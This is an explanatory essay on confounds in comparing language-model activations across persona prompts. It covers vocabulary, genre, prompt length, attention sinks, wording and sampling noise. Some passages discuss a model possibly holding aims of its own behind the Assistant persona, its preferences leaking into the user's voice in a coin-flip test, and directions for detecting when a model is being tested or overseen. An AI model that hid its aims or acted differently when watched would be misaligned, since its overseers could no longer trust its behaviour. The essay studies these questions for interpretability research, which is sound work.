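# Confounds in comparing language model internals across different persona prompts

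## What is measured when a model is given two personas

A *persona prompt* is text placed before a task that tells a language model which character to speak as. To learn what such a prompt does inside the network, researchers record the network's internal activity under two or more persona prompts and compare the recordings. They may conclude from a difference that the network represents who is speaking, or from a match that it works the same way whoever speaks. A *confound* is anything besides the character that changed between the recordings and could have produced the same result. Persona comparisons have many confounds because a persona prompt changes much more than the character.

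Suppose a researcher asks the same model "How do I boil an egg?" twice, once after a prompt that makes it a sea captain and once after a prompt that makes it a tax accountant. The captain might start with "Ahoy" and mention the galley stove, while the accountant might give a numbered list with the minutes in a column. Both will probably recommend about the same number of minutes.

### From text to numbers

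A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting human writing well requires some model of the people in it. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, for example, the network needs a working model of Obama. Persona prompts work because the network has learned to model people in this way. After this initial training, developers train the network further on dialogues so that by default it produces the lines of one character, a helpful AI usually called the Assistant.

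The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each read it and add something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*, and *activations* here means the numbers in that stream at a given layer and token. A mechanism called attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which part of such a system could count as a mind, gives the example of Llama 3 70B, where the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate channels from the 100 tokens before it. So the activations at the word "egg" in the captain's answer depend on both the persona prompt and every word the captain has already used. The mechanism works the same way whether the model generated those words or somebody pasted them in, since both go through the same weights.

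Nobody can interpret thousands of raw numbers, so every comparison uses some tool. The simplest is a *direction*, a line in activation space that researchers take to stand for a property. They often find it by subtracting one average activation from another. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, trained to predict a property from activations. A *feature dictionary* is a learned set of directions, called *features*, that represents each activation as a sum of a few active features, each with a strength at each token. The dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct activations from these features.

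These tools can find different directions for the same concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept with directions for *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. In every model tested, the direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered it best. A good probe for "sea captain" is therefore weak evidence about what makes the model talk like a sea captain.

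Researchers also have to choose which tokens to use. An answer of 200 tokens yields 200 vectors per layer, and most studies use *pooling*, which reduces them to one vector, typically by averaging.

### The standard procedure

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure to map 275 roles, from editor to ghost, in three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

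Lu and colleagues had another model write five role prompts for each character and a shared list of 240 questions. They wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They paired every prompt with every question, which gave 1,200 free-form answers per character. A third model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (still identifying as an AI, with some traits of the role) or not in character. They discarded the answers that were not in character, treated full and partial role-play separately, and computed a vector only when they had at least ten answers.

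For the answers that survived, they recorded the residual stream, in most analyses at the middle layer, and averaged over all response tokens. With each answer counting equally, the *role vector* for a persona $p$ is

$$
r_p = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h_{i,t}\right)
$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the activation at token $t$ of answer $i$, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer, and $N_p$ is the number of answers kept. The captain and the accountant then differ by a *difference of means*:

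$$
d = r_{\text{captain}} - r_{\text{accountant}}
$$

The Assistant Axis has the same form. It is the model's average activation in its default character minus the average of all fully in-character role vectors. Researchers usually compare two such vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the vectors for the 275 roles. The largest dimension ran from characters like bards and ghosts to characters like evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant near the evaluators and consultants. Steering toward the Assistant's end made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests framed as role-play, so this dimension does affect behaviour. But steering cannot separate a speaker from that speaker's manner of writing,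 because steering along a direction that mixes the two changes both.

Lu and colleagues also found that these persona dimensions cover between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in ordinary chat replies. They suggest that the rest likely reflects content and syntax. That seems right, but the persona dimensions themselves could also reflect content and syntax, because each $r_p$ is an average over text that only one character wrote.

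In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues took the answers that the chat version of Gemma had written in character and fed them to the base version, which had not been through assistant training. Although the base model had written none of this text, each of its role vectors matched the chat model's vector for the same role at a cosine above 0.99. Some of that similarity is expected, since averages of raw activations tend to share a large common part whatever the role. The top three dimensions of variation, computed after subtracting the mean, agreed at 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues infer that the chat model inherited its persona dimensions from pre-training, but the result is also consistent with role vectors that mostly reflect the text the model is given.

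### Whose goals are they?

These measurement issues matter mainly because they bear on a dispute about what a language model is. If researchers find something inside a model that works like a goal or a plan, the dispute is over whether it belongs to the character who is speaking or to the network that predicts the text.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters it simulates. One argument for this view is that the network already learned to model agents of every sort in pre-training, and further training can reuse that ability more easily than it can build a new agent from scratch. Another is that trained assistants tend to behave like plain text predictors outside the chat format. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about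 cats without chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook.

The opposite view, called "shoggoth" after a fictional alien creature, is that the network has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Its defenders can cite chess and Go programs, which show that training from scratch can produce goal-directed networks with no human character in them. They can also cite a coin-flip experiment that Marks and colleagues report. In the text given to the model, a user promises the Assistant a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails, and the text stops just before the result. In one such case Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model stayed near even odds. The pattern held across many variants. The Assistant's preferences therefore shaped text written in the *user's*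 voice. A shoggoth theorist takes this as evidence that the preferences belong to the network itself, while an operating-system theorist replies that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other voices. Marks and colleagues think the evidence settles little, and they also describe intermediate positions, such as one in which a simple learned mechanism chooses which character to play.

Beckmann and Butlin are also undecided about where one mind ends and another begins. One of their leading candidates for a mind is the model as it runs through a single conversation, and two others make the persona part of what counts as one individual.

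Swapping the captain for the accountant can show whether a plan belongs to the character or to the network only if the two characters would plan differently. Both want the egg out of the water at the right moment, so both theories predict the same "timer" activity under the two prompts. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap between personas and a model's default behavior. It replayed scenes from books and scripts with a model in the leading roles, and compared the model's action at each decision with what the same model did without the persona. In three choices out of four, the default action was already one that the persona would accept.

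The forum post *role playing vs self modelling* argues that the Assistant and a simulated John F. Kennedy are not equivalent, because a model that works with users and code all day receives constant evidence that it is an AI and none that it is a president. The post maintains this even though current methods have not found a clear internal difference between the two. It suggests that a man who has come to believe he is Jesus would probably use much the same brain representations for the world around him as before, and that the differences might be subtle and in unexpected places.

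### What else changes with the speaker

Settling the dispute requires measuring the *speaker effect*, the part of an internal difference that is due only to who is represented as speaking. The vector $d$ contains this part along with several others.

The biggest confound is probably the text the model writes. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models the same tasks with and without an assigned role. Strict compliance with formatting instructions fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. Scores for expert depth rose by nearly 20 points in the Qwen3.5 models but hardly moved in Claude Sonnet 4.6, so how the text changes also depends on the model. Differences compound as the model writes, because once a captain persona has written "Ahoy", every later token is generated with "Ahoy" in the context. This especially affects methods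 that average over a model's own answers. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) notes that, of the several recipes it surveys for extracting directions, only the persona-vector recipe produces a direction that depends on generated text. The judge in the Lu procedure can add to the problem because it keeps the answers that sound most like the role.

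Whether a difference in vocabulary counts as a confound depends on the question. Salty vocabulary is a consequence of being a sea captain, so a measurement of the persona prompt's total effect should include it. But a researcher who wants to know whether a plan belongs to the speaker has to control for it.

The prompts themselves differ in wording and usually in length, and attention lets every token of the answer draw on that wording. A feature that fires on the phrase "You are" can therefore be mistaken for a role-play feature. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of Gemma 3 4B, by rewording the instruction to "You're" or "Respond as" and discarding features at the turn boundary that did not stay active often enough. They also found that role-play personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant. The captain prompt thus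 adds to the Assistant more than it replaces it, and some prompts add very little. Lu and colleagues observed that models given roles like lawyer or debugger typically still identify as an AI. If the same is true of the accountant prompt, the comparison is between a captain and an Assistant with some knowledge of tax.

The measuring tool may also fit one persona better than another. A feature dictionary may describe plain prose well and sailors' dialect badly, in which case the captain's activations look odd because of the dictionary's poor fit. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) found a similar calibration problem when it repeated the Assistant Axis procedure on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Lu and colleagues had proposed a floor on the axis, below which a safety system would push the model back toward the Assistant. When the floor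 was set on English, the model's average *default* state fell below it in all 30 other languages. Yoo and colleagues think that the default in languages with little training data may really sit closer to role-play. Even so, a safety system that treats ordinary German answers as a departure from the Assistant is at least partly measuring the language rather than the persona.

Sampling noise is the easiest of these to underrate. Yoo and colleagues ran the procedure twice in English and got axes with a cosine of 0.969, but two runs in Swahili gave a cosine of only 0.886. If English and Swahili shared the same true axis and the errors were independent, noise alone would lower the expected cosine between them to about $\sqrt{0.969 \times 0.886} \approx 0.93$. They observed 0.378, which noise alone does not explain. A persona study that reported a cosine of 0.93 as evidence of a real difference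 could not rule out noise unless it had repeated its own runs.

Any of these can also hide a real difference. If the difference between speakers appears at only a few tokens, such as "I" and "my galley", averaging over 200 tokens nearly erases it. A dictionary with no feature for the relevant property cannot detect that property under either prompt. Too few answers leave a wide margin of error, and a failure to find a difference can then be mistaken for evidence that there is none. The effect of the text can also oppose the effect of the speaker and cancel it.

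Nor can one measure each source separately and subtract. Imagine feeding both answers to the model behind both prompts and measuring the average activation along some direction (the numbers are invented):

| | Captain's answer | Accountant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Captain prompt | 10 | 3 |
| Accountant prompt | 7 | 2 |

The ordinary comparison sets the top left cell against the bottom right and finds a difference of 8. Changing the prompt moves the reading by 3 on the captain's answer and by 1 on the accountant's. Changing the text moves it by 7 under the captain prompt and by 5 under the accountant prompt. There is no single correct way to split the difference between prompt and text, because the prompt has a larger effect on some texts than on others. The prompt's share also can't be read as the speaker effect, since the two prompts differ in wording and length as well as in character.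 Interactions of this kind can be large. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that much of the variation in a common probing score came from how each model responded to each wording. A correction worked out for one model and one pair of prompts may therefore be wrong for another model or pair.

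## Genre and vocabulary: when the text differs, not the speaker

The captain and the accountant write in different genres and use different words, and activations carry a lot of information about both genre and vocabulary. Because the residual stream starts out as a vector for the token, the word stays readable well into the network. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear probes on 25 models to recover the dictionary form of a word ("walk" for "walked") from the activations at that word. In English the probes were right 80 to 100% of the time in the early layers and less often in deeper ones, though large models kept more of the information. Li and Subramani also gave every word a random label, and the same kind of probe learned these labels about as well as the real dictionary forms. So a probe can learn almost any label that goes along with particular words,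 including "captain".

A text's genre can also be identified from a model's activations. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) averaged Mistral-7B's activations over short passages, with no personas involved, and trained simple classifiers to identify the kind of text. With five kinds, including narrative, speech and code, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98 (misses and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). With eight kinds of web page, which resemble each other more, the best score was 0.71.

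### How word counts become a persona direction

Suppose, as a simplification, that the activation at each token is the sum of a vector $u(w)$ for the word $w$ and a vector $s$ for the speaker. Averaging over an answer gives

$$
\bar h = \sum_w f_w\,u(w) + s
$$

where $f_w$ is the share of the answer's tokens that are the word $w$. The difference of means between the two personas is then

$$
d = \sum_w \left(f_w^{\text{captain}} - f_w^{\text{accountant}}\right)u(w) + \left(s_{\text{captain}} - s_{\text{accountant}}\right)
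$$

The last bracket is the speaker effect, and everything before it is a weighted word count. Subtracting averages does not separate the two. In a real network, context changes each word's vector, so the sum is never this simple, but the word term remains. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which, late in a long context, the current token and the task together explained most of the variance in the activations.

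A toy example shows how large a difference the word term alone can produce. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 at a nautical word and 0 at any other word. The second represents everything about the speaker and is 4 at every token under both prompts. Every answer is 200 tokens long. The accountant has a few clients with boats, so the accountant's answers may also contain some nautical words.

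| | Nautical words per answer | First number, averaged | Second number, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 16 to 24, mean 20 | 0.08 to 0.12, mean 0.10 | 4 |
| Accountant | 0 to 4, mean 2 | 0 to 0.02, mean 0.01 | 4 |

The difference of means is $d = (0.09,\ 0)$. A probe that answers "captain" whenever the first average exceeds 0.05 is right every time, including on new answers. A researcher who saw only that accuracy might report that the model represents who is speaking, although the speaker number never changed. The accuracy comes mostly from averaging over 200 tokens, which makes a small difference in the frequency of nautical tokens easy to detect. Given one random token, the best possible guess is right only 54.5% of the time, because nine in ten of the captain's tokens aren't nautical either.

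In the same example, cosine similarity could also hide a difference between speakers. The two average vectors, $(0.10,\ 4)$ and $(0.01,\ 4)$, have a cosine above 0.999. This doesn't show that the persona makes no difference, because the cosine would still be above 0.999 if the captain's speaker number were 5.

Steering doesn't settle the matter, since it can change the vocabulary too. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of synthetic stories, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. For 20 of the concepts, they counted characteristic words in the output of Qwen3-8B. Strong steering raised the share of such words from 1.87% to 3.99%. The concepts whose words increased most tended to get somewhat better scores from the model that judged the output, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, so inserting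 the right words probably explains only part of why steering works.

### Detecting the benchmark instead of the reasoning

Even a label that sounds deeper than vocabulary, such as the kind of reasoning a problem requires, can have this problem. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, using each benchmark to represent one kind of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for generalising from cases, and αNLI for choosing the best explanation. They recorded Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe classified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

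But all the deduction problems came from LogiQA, and each of the other two types also came from a single benchmark. When Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to name the benchmark instead, it also scored 100%, which was inevitable because both sets of labels group the problems in the same way. The benchmarks differ in topic, wording and layout. For example, αNLI problems have two possible answers, while the others have four. The probe was still nearly perfect on the other two benchmarks when αNLI was dropped, so it wasn't relying only on the number of options.

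Sahoo and colleagues then ran a residual analysis. They fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the benchmark, number of options and response length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

I think the evidence is weaker than that, for a reason that matters to persona studies.

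Each kind of reasoning has its own benchmark, so the regression subtracts each kind's average activation and leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate. The probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the network had used three quite different mechanisms. Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the step may remove genuine signal. They leave to future work a version that regresses out only the number of options and the length.

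Their steering test is a better kind of control. On problems the model had got wrong, they added the difference between two kinds' average activations. The model then solved 40% of the problems, compared with 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 problems, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

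So the perfect score isn't evidence for separate modes of reasoning, though the study doesn't rule them out either. A persona study has the same problem if only the captain prompt ever produces nautical text. Regressing out the vocabulary afterwards would also remove the effect of the captain persona. The data has to vary the speaker and the text separately, for instance by including an accountant who writes about boats.

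### How much do the words explain?

When label and text overlap only partly, researchers can check how well the words alone predict the label. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) did this for Bloom's taxonomy in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*. The taxonomy, which comes from education, sorts questions into six levels, from "Remember" to "Create". They trained probes on four models' activations at the last token of each of 1,128 questions. The probes reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

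The verb in a question could give away its level, since "define" suggests Remember and "design" suggests Create. To test this, Raimondi and Gabbrielli trained a classifier on TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts that give rarer words more weight. It reached 73%. A classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning, reached 62%. Question length did not differ significantly between levels, but the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.053).

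Word counts thus account for about three quarters of the probe's accuracy above chance, and the remaining 17 points come from something the baselines missed, which may not be cognitive level. A TF-IDF classifier ignores word order, and it has to learn that "enumerate" and "list" are related from under a thousand short questions, whereas a language model has already learned this. The questions also come from two merged datasets, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli did not test whether a probe could identify which dataset a question came from. The probe mostly confused neighbouring levels, which supports their view that it detects cognitive level. The exception was Apply and Create, which they suspect it confused because both often use commands. Their steering experiment adds little evidence, because they pushed activations toward "Create" and then used the same probe to measure success.

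A baseline can also fail in a way that makes the probe look better than it is. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles as British or Chinese academics. A probe on the averaged activations identified the nationality 96.8% of the time, while a TF-IDF classifier scored 37.1%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Jackson and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the probe had access to more than vocabulary, but a score that far below chance means the classifier learned something that is reliably wrong on new texts. The likely reason is that every writing task appeared under both nationalities, so the training text most similar to a test text was often the same task with the opposite label. The 60-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the words contribute. They probably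 contribute something, since the tokens with the strongest signal included "supervisory" and "considerable" on the British side and "globalization" and "international" on the Chinese side, but hedges, passives and other grammatical markers did not differ significantly across the full texts.

Scherbakov and colleagues went further and changed the words in their stories, which are easy to sort by vocabulary. In the pair about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories on one side and in none on the other. Across all 1,036 pairs, a scorer that used only words had a median AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random story from one side above a random story from the other. For ten concepts, they replaced the 60 most telling words with fillers such as "thing" and "place" and recomputed the directions. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of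 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, and the other two had cosines of 0.91 and 0.78.

Vocabulary could have produced these directions, but most of them did not need the most telling words. Thousands of other words remained in the stories, and a direction could still depend on small differences spread across many of them. Even so, a high score for a word-only classifier is a reason for caution about a persona direction but does not refute it.

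### One trait in three kinds of text

Genre can change a direction even when the trait stays the same. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied *persona vectors*, which are differences between a model's mean activations on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite. They used the base version of OLMo-3-7B and prompted it to portray a character called Alex as evil in three formats. In the *description* format, the model reads a sketch of Alex's character and continues a sentence about him, for example one in which Alex finds a neighbour's lost wallet. In *dialogue* it writes Alex's next line in a conversation, and in *narration* it continues a story. They steered the model with the vector from each format on test prompts in all three. A judge model scored how evil the results were from 0 to 100, and the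 table gives the increase over unsteered text, which scored below 2.

| Vector taken from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All of these increases are statistically significant except the one for the dialogue vector on narration (p = 0.064). The order of the vectors is less certain, because a second judge model ranked the dialogue vector first on average.

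The vectors all work across formats, yet the cosine between any two is below 0.5. They also made Alex evil in somewhat different ways. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind with every vector. But the description vector produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and hardly any cruelty for pleasure. The cosines were also low in a second model, Apertus-8B, but there the dialogue vector produced more cruelty for pleasure.

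Some of the disagreement between the vectors may be sampling noise. The filter for coherence and evilness kept only 72% of the description pairs, 28% of the narration pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs. Scherbakov and colleagues found that two directions for the same concept had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 when each came from 8 stories per side, and 0.91 to 0.93 with 128. If each format started with 100 pairs and the noise was similar, sampling alone would lower the cosine between the description and narration vectors to about 0.8, and cosines with the dialogue vector to between 0.6 and 0.7. The observed cosines are even lower, so the format probably matters, but less than the raw values suggest.

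This is a problem for any comparison in which the captain tells stories and the accountant explains, because two speakers with exactly the same trait could end up with quite different vectors. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports a related difficulty with vectors for the Big Five personality traits, whose effect on the output depended strongly on context.

### Is style part of the persona?

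A defender of the ordinary comparison can object that removing style removes the thing under study. The network learned about characters from text, so a way of writing may be most of what it has learned about any of them. A sea captain who writes exactly like an accountant is hardly a sea captain. On this view, a finding of "no speaker effect" follows from the method, much as the fall to chance did in the residual analysis of reasoning modes.

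Some evidence from inside the network supports this. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found three heads in a single layer that contributed strongly to the vectors for all six personas tested, from evil to humorous. They call these "Style Modulation Heads". When they switched off these and other high-scoring heads in Qwen, the persona largely disappeared from the output, while scores on a test of factual knowledge stayed stable. If the same few heads carry both persona and style, researchers can't subtract one without the other.

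However, the main experiments score traits such as evil or humour and don't measure style separately from persona, so the heads' name assumes part of what the objection needs to show. Stable factual knowledge is also weak evidence about goals. Izawa and colleagues themselves conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts", because pushing these heads toward harmful personas sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering elsewhere did.

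Other work finds that style is only one of several parts of a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) measured an overlap of only 0.182 between persona directions and style directions. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the largest dimension of variation between personas seems to track how far the persona constrains behaviour, the second how strongly the model adopts an identity, and only the third style. Personas also change what characters do, and rewriting the text in another style would not remove that difference. In the replayed stories of Zhang and colleagues, when the persona and the model's default called for different actions, five of the six models followed the persona 54 to 68% of the time, and Gemini did so 36% of the time. One character, Sela, investigates and confronts people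 when her persona is in place, but waits or approaches cautiously without it.

Whether style is a confound therefore depends on the claim. The Charles Darwin prompt in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists his manner (a careful, evidence-driven naturalist) separately from the limits of his knowledge (no DNA, nothing after 1882). Victorian prose, like the captain's salty vocabulary, is part of the effect if the claim is about how the model talks, but a confound if the claim is that the model represents different things as true when it speaks as Darwin. A modern biologist can imitate Victorian prose, and Darwin in plain modern English still shouldn't know about DNA, so a test of belief has to present the same proposition in the same words under both prompts.

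Goals and plans mostly belong with beliefs. A persona can intend to take the egg out after nine minutes whether it writes a shanty or a spreadsheet, so a difference that disappears once the wording matches is not good evidence of different plans. Plans about words are the exception. If a poet persona chooses a rhyme before writing the line, that word is the content of the plan, so a control that removed all differences in vocabulary would also remove the plan.

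The objection also partly applies to beliefs and goals, because style is evidence of who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues found that a model without the persona text could at first infer the character from the story so far, although the match grew worse as the story went on. Removing all the captain's habits from the text leaves the network with less evidence that a captain is speaking, which may weaken its representation of him. A difference that remains after the wording is matched is therefore stronger evidence for a speaker effect than its disappearance would be against one.

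## Prompt length, token position and choice of wording

Suppose a model gives the same answer about the egg, word for word, under the captain and accountant prompts. Its activations along that answer would still differ, because they also depend on the prompt, and the two prompts are different texts. Some of the difference may come from the character. The rest depends on how many tokens the prompt has, their positions, and which of many possible sentences the researcher chose to introduce the captain.

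### How extra tokens reach the answer

An attention head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the vectors those tokens supply, weighted by share. Extra tokens therefore take attention from all the others. Let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the original tokens and $Z_{\text{new}}$ the same sum for the extra ones. As long as the original scores stay the same, the head's output changes from $o$ to

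$$
o' = \lambda\,o + (1-\lambda)\,\bar v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{Z}{Z+Z_{\text{new}}}
$$

where $\bar v_{\text{new}}$ is the weighted average of the extra tokens' vectors. If the extra tokens draw 10% of the attention, the head keeps 90% of its old output and mixes in 10% of theirs, whatever they mean.

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, measured this by putting a long run of meaningless slashes between the system prompt and a maths question and comparing attention with and without it. Each slash drew little attention, but the meaningful tokens drew less than before, especially those that had drawn the most. Shi and colleagues argue that the run pushes the outputs at all later tokens in roughly the same direction, because every slash supplies nearly the same vector. All six models also solved more problems with the slashes, by 0.3 to 2.6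 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark and by 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the effect varied with the length and type of filler, so the benefit to reasoning is less certain than the change in activations.

A constant shift in activations is a problem for persona studies because averaging over 200 tokens removes random variation but not the shift. If the captain prompt is 60 tokens longer than the accountant prompt, the difference of means may contain such a shift, and a probe could use it to tell the two prompts apart every time. Any estimate of its size in the middle layers, where many persona studies measure activations, would be a guess. Shi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the first layer and argue that a normalisation step absorbs much of it.

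An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of many heads' attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token of the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that sinks form there because the first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore transforms it the same way in every prompt, which pushes a few of its activations to enormous values. Full stops and newlines can behave similarly because in many heads they attend almost only to themselves.

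*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) supports this explanation. Moving the special marker that normally opens a text to the 12th position of a 16-token sequence left the sink at the first position. In a second test, on Llama-3.2-3B, forcing the 16th token to concentrate its attention on itself turned it into a sink, raising its score on a 0-to-1 sink measure from 0.001 to 0.74. The same intervention on Mistral-7B raised the score only from 0.04 to 0.15.

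Two persona prompts that open with the same token share the attention sink at that token, so it is unlikely to cause a difference between them. But a captain prompt of five short sentences has more full stops than an accountant prompt of one long sentence, and may therefore have more sinks. Any effect of these extra sinks on a persona reading is also conjecture.

Sinks matter more when a study averages over the prompt's own tokens. Suppose one activation is 1,000 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 20 over a 50-token prompt and 10 over a 100-token prompt, even though the prompts differ only in length. A study can avoid this artefact by leaving out the first token or by averaging over the answer alone, as Lu and colleagues do. Newer attention designs may also shrink it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports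 that adding a gate halved the largest activations but hardly changed attention to the first token, so a design that shrinks the artefact may leave the sink in place.

The position of the answer is a less likely confound. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them. A longer prompt shifts the whole answer later, which increases its distance from earlier text but leaves the distances within it unchanged. The increased distance could still affect a persona measurement, but this is conjecture until someone tests it by renumbering the positions without adding tokens.

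Answer length may also affect a model's activations. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a single linear layer could predict from a model's activations how many tokens it had left to generate. If the captain's answers run to 200 tokens and the accountant's to 100, the number of tokens left averages about 100 for the captain and 50 for the accountant. Averaging activations over each answer would preserve that difference, and a probe could use it to separate the personas. The study did not involve personas, so this too is an inference.

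### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

The most thorough measurement of how wording affects a direction comes from research on *evaluation awareness*, meaning whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël built directions as differences of means, as persona studies do, but between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. He wrote six texts of each kind and paired them in all 36 ways. Each pair counts as one wording here. One of the test texts describes a trial that an oversight team watches live, and one of the ordinary-use texts describes a private chat that nobody records. The task that followed was identical byte for byte.

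Across ten models from four families, directions built from the same wording but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, so a single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly. Directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.3749. Each wording consisted of a test text and an ordinary-use text. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all wordings, 39.9% was specific to the test text and 31.5% was specific to the ordinary-use text. Some of the compared wordings shared one of their two texts, which raised the average cosine, so directions from wordings with no text in common probably have a cosine nearer 0.27.

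Noël averaged activations over the prompt, so the wording's tokens could have dominated the result because there were many of them. He repeated the measurement at the last token alone. Cosine similarity was 0.3520 across wordings and 0.9835 within a wording, so the gap does not depend on averaging.

The choice of wording also changed whether larger models appeared more aware of tests. Researchers had studied this by scoring such directions on how well they separate test items from ordinary requests and comparing the scores across model sizes, but two published studies disagreed. Noël computed the score for four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that its correlation with model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. With the oversight text on the test side, the correlation was +0.94 when the ordinary-use text described an agent midway through a job and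 −0.82 when it described the private chat.

These correlations were not random, though each is fragile because it covers only four points. When Noël split the test items in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave both positive and negative correlations.

### Why more wordings help where more items do not

Noël analysed the scores with *generalizability theory*, a method from psychology that divides the variance in a score among the choices made in measuring it. For example, if one examiner in an oral exam favours quick candidates and another favours careful ones, they will rank the same candidates differently. More questions from the first examiner will only show more precisely whom that examiner prefers, so the school needs more examiners to find out who does best in general.

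In Noël's study the models are the candidates, the wordings are the examiners and the test items are the questions. The *generalizability coefficient* runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the differences between models' average scores that would hold up under new wordings and new items:

$$
E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}
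$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings, $n$ is the number of blocks of items, and $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models. The term $\sigma_{mw}^2$ measures how much the differences between models vary across wordings, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how much they vary across blocks, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ is the residual variance. The formula omits any wording effect that raises every model's score equally, because it does not change the differences between models.

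The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. If $\sigma_m^2$ is set to 1, the limits that Noël reports correspond to a $\sigma_{mw}^2$ of about 46 and a $\sigma_{mi}^2$ of about 3.4. With one wording and unlimited items, the $\sigma_{mi}^2$ term drops to zero and the coefficient is $1/(1+46)$, or about 0.02. With unlimited wordings and Noël's four blocks of items, the $\sigma_{mw}^2$ term drops to zero and the coefficient rises to $1/(1+3.4/4)$, or about 0.54.

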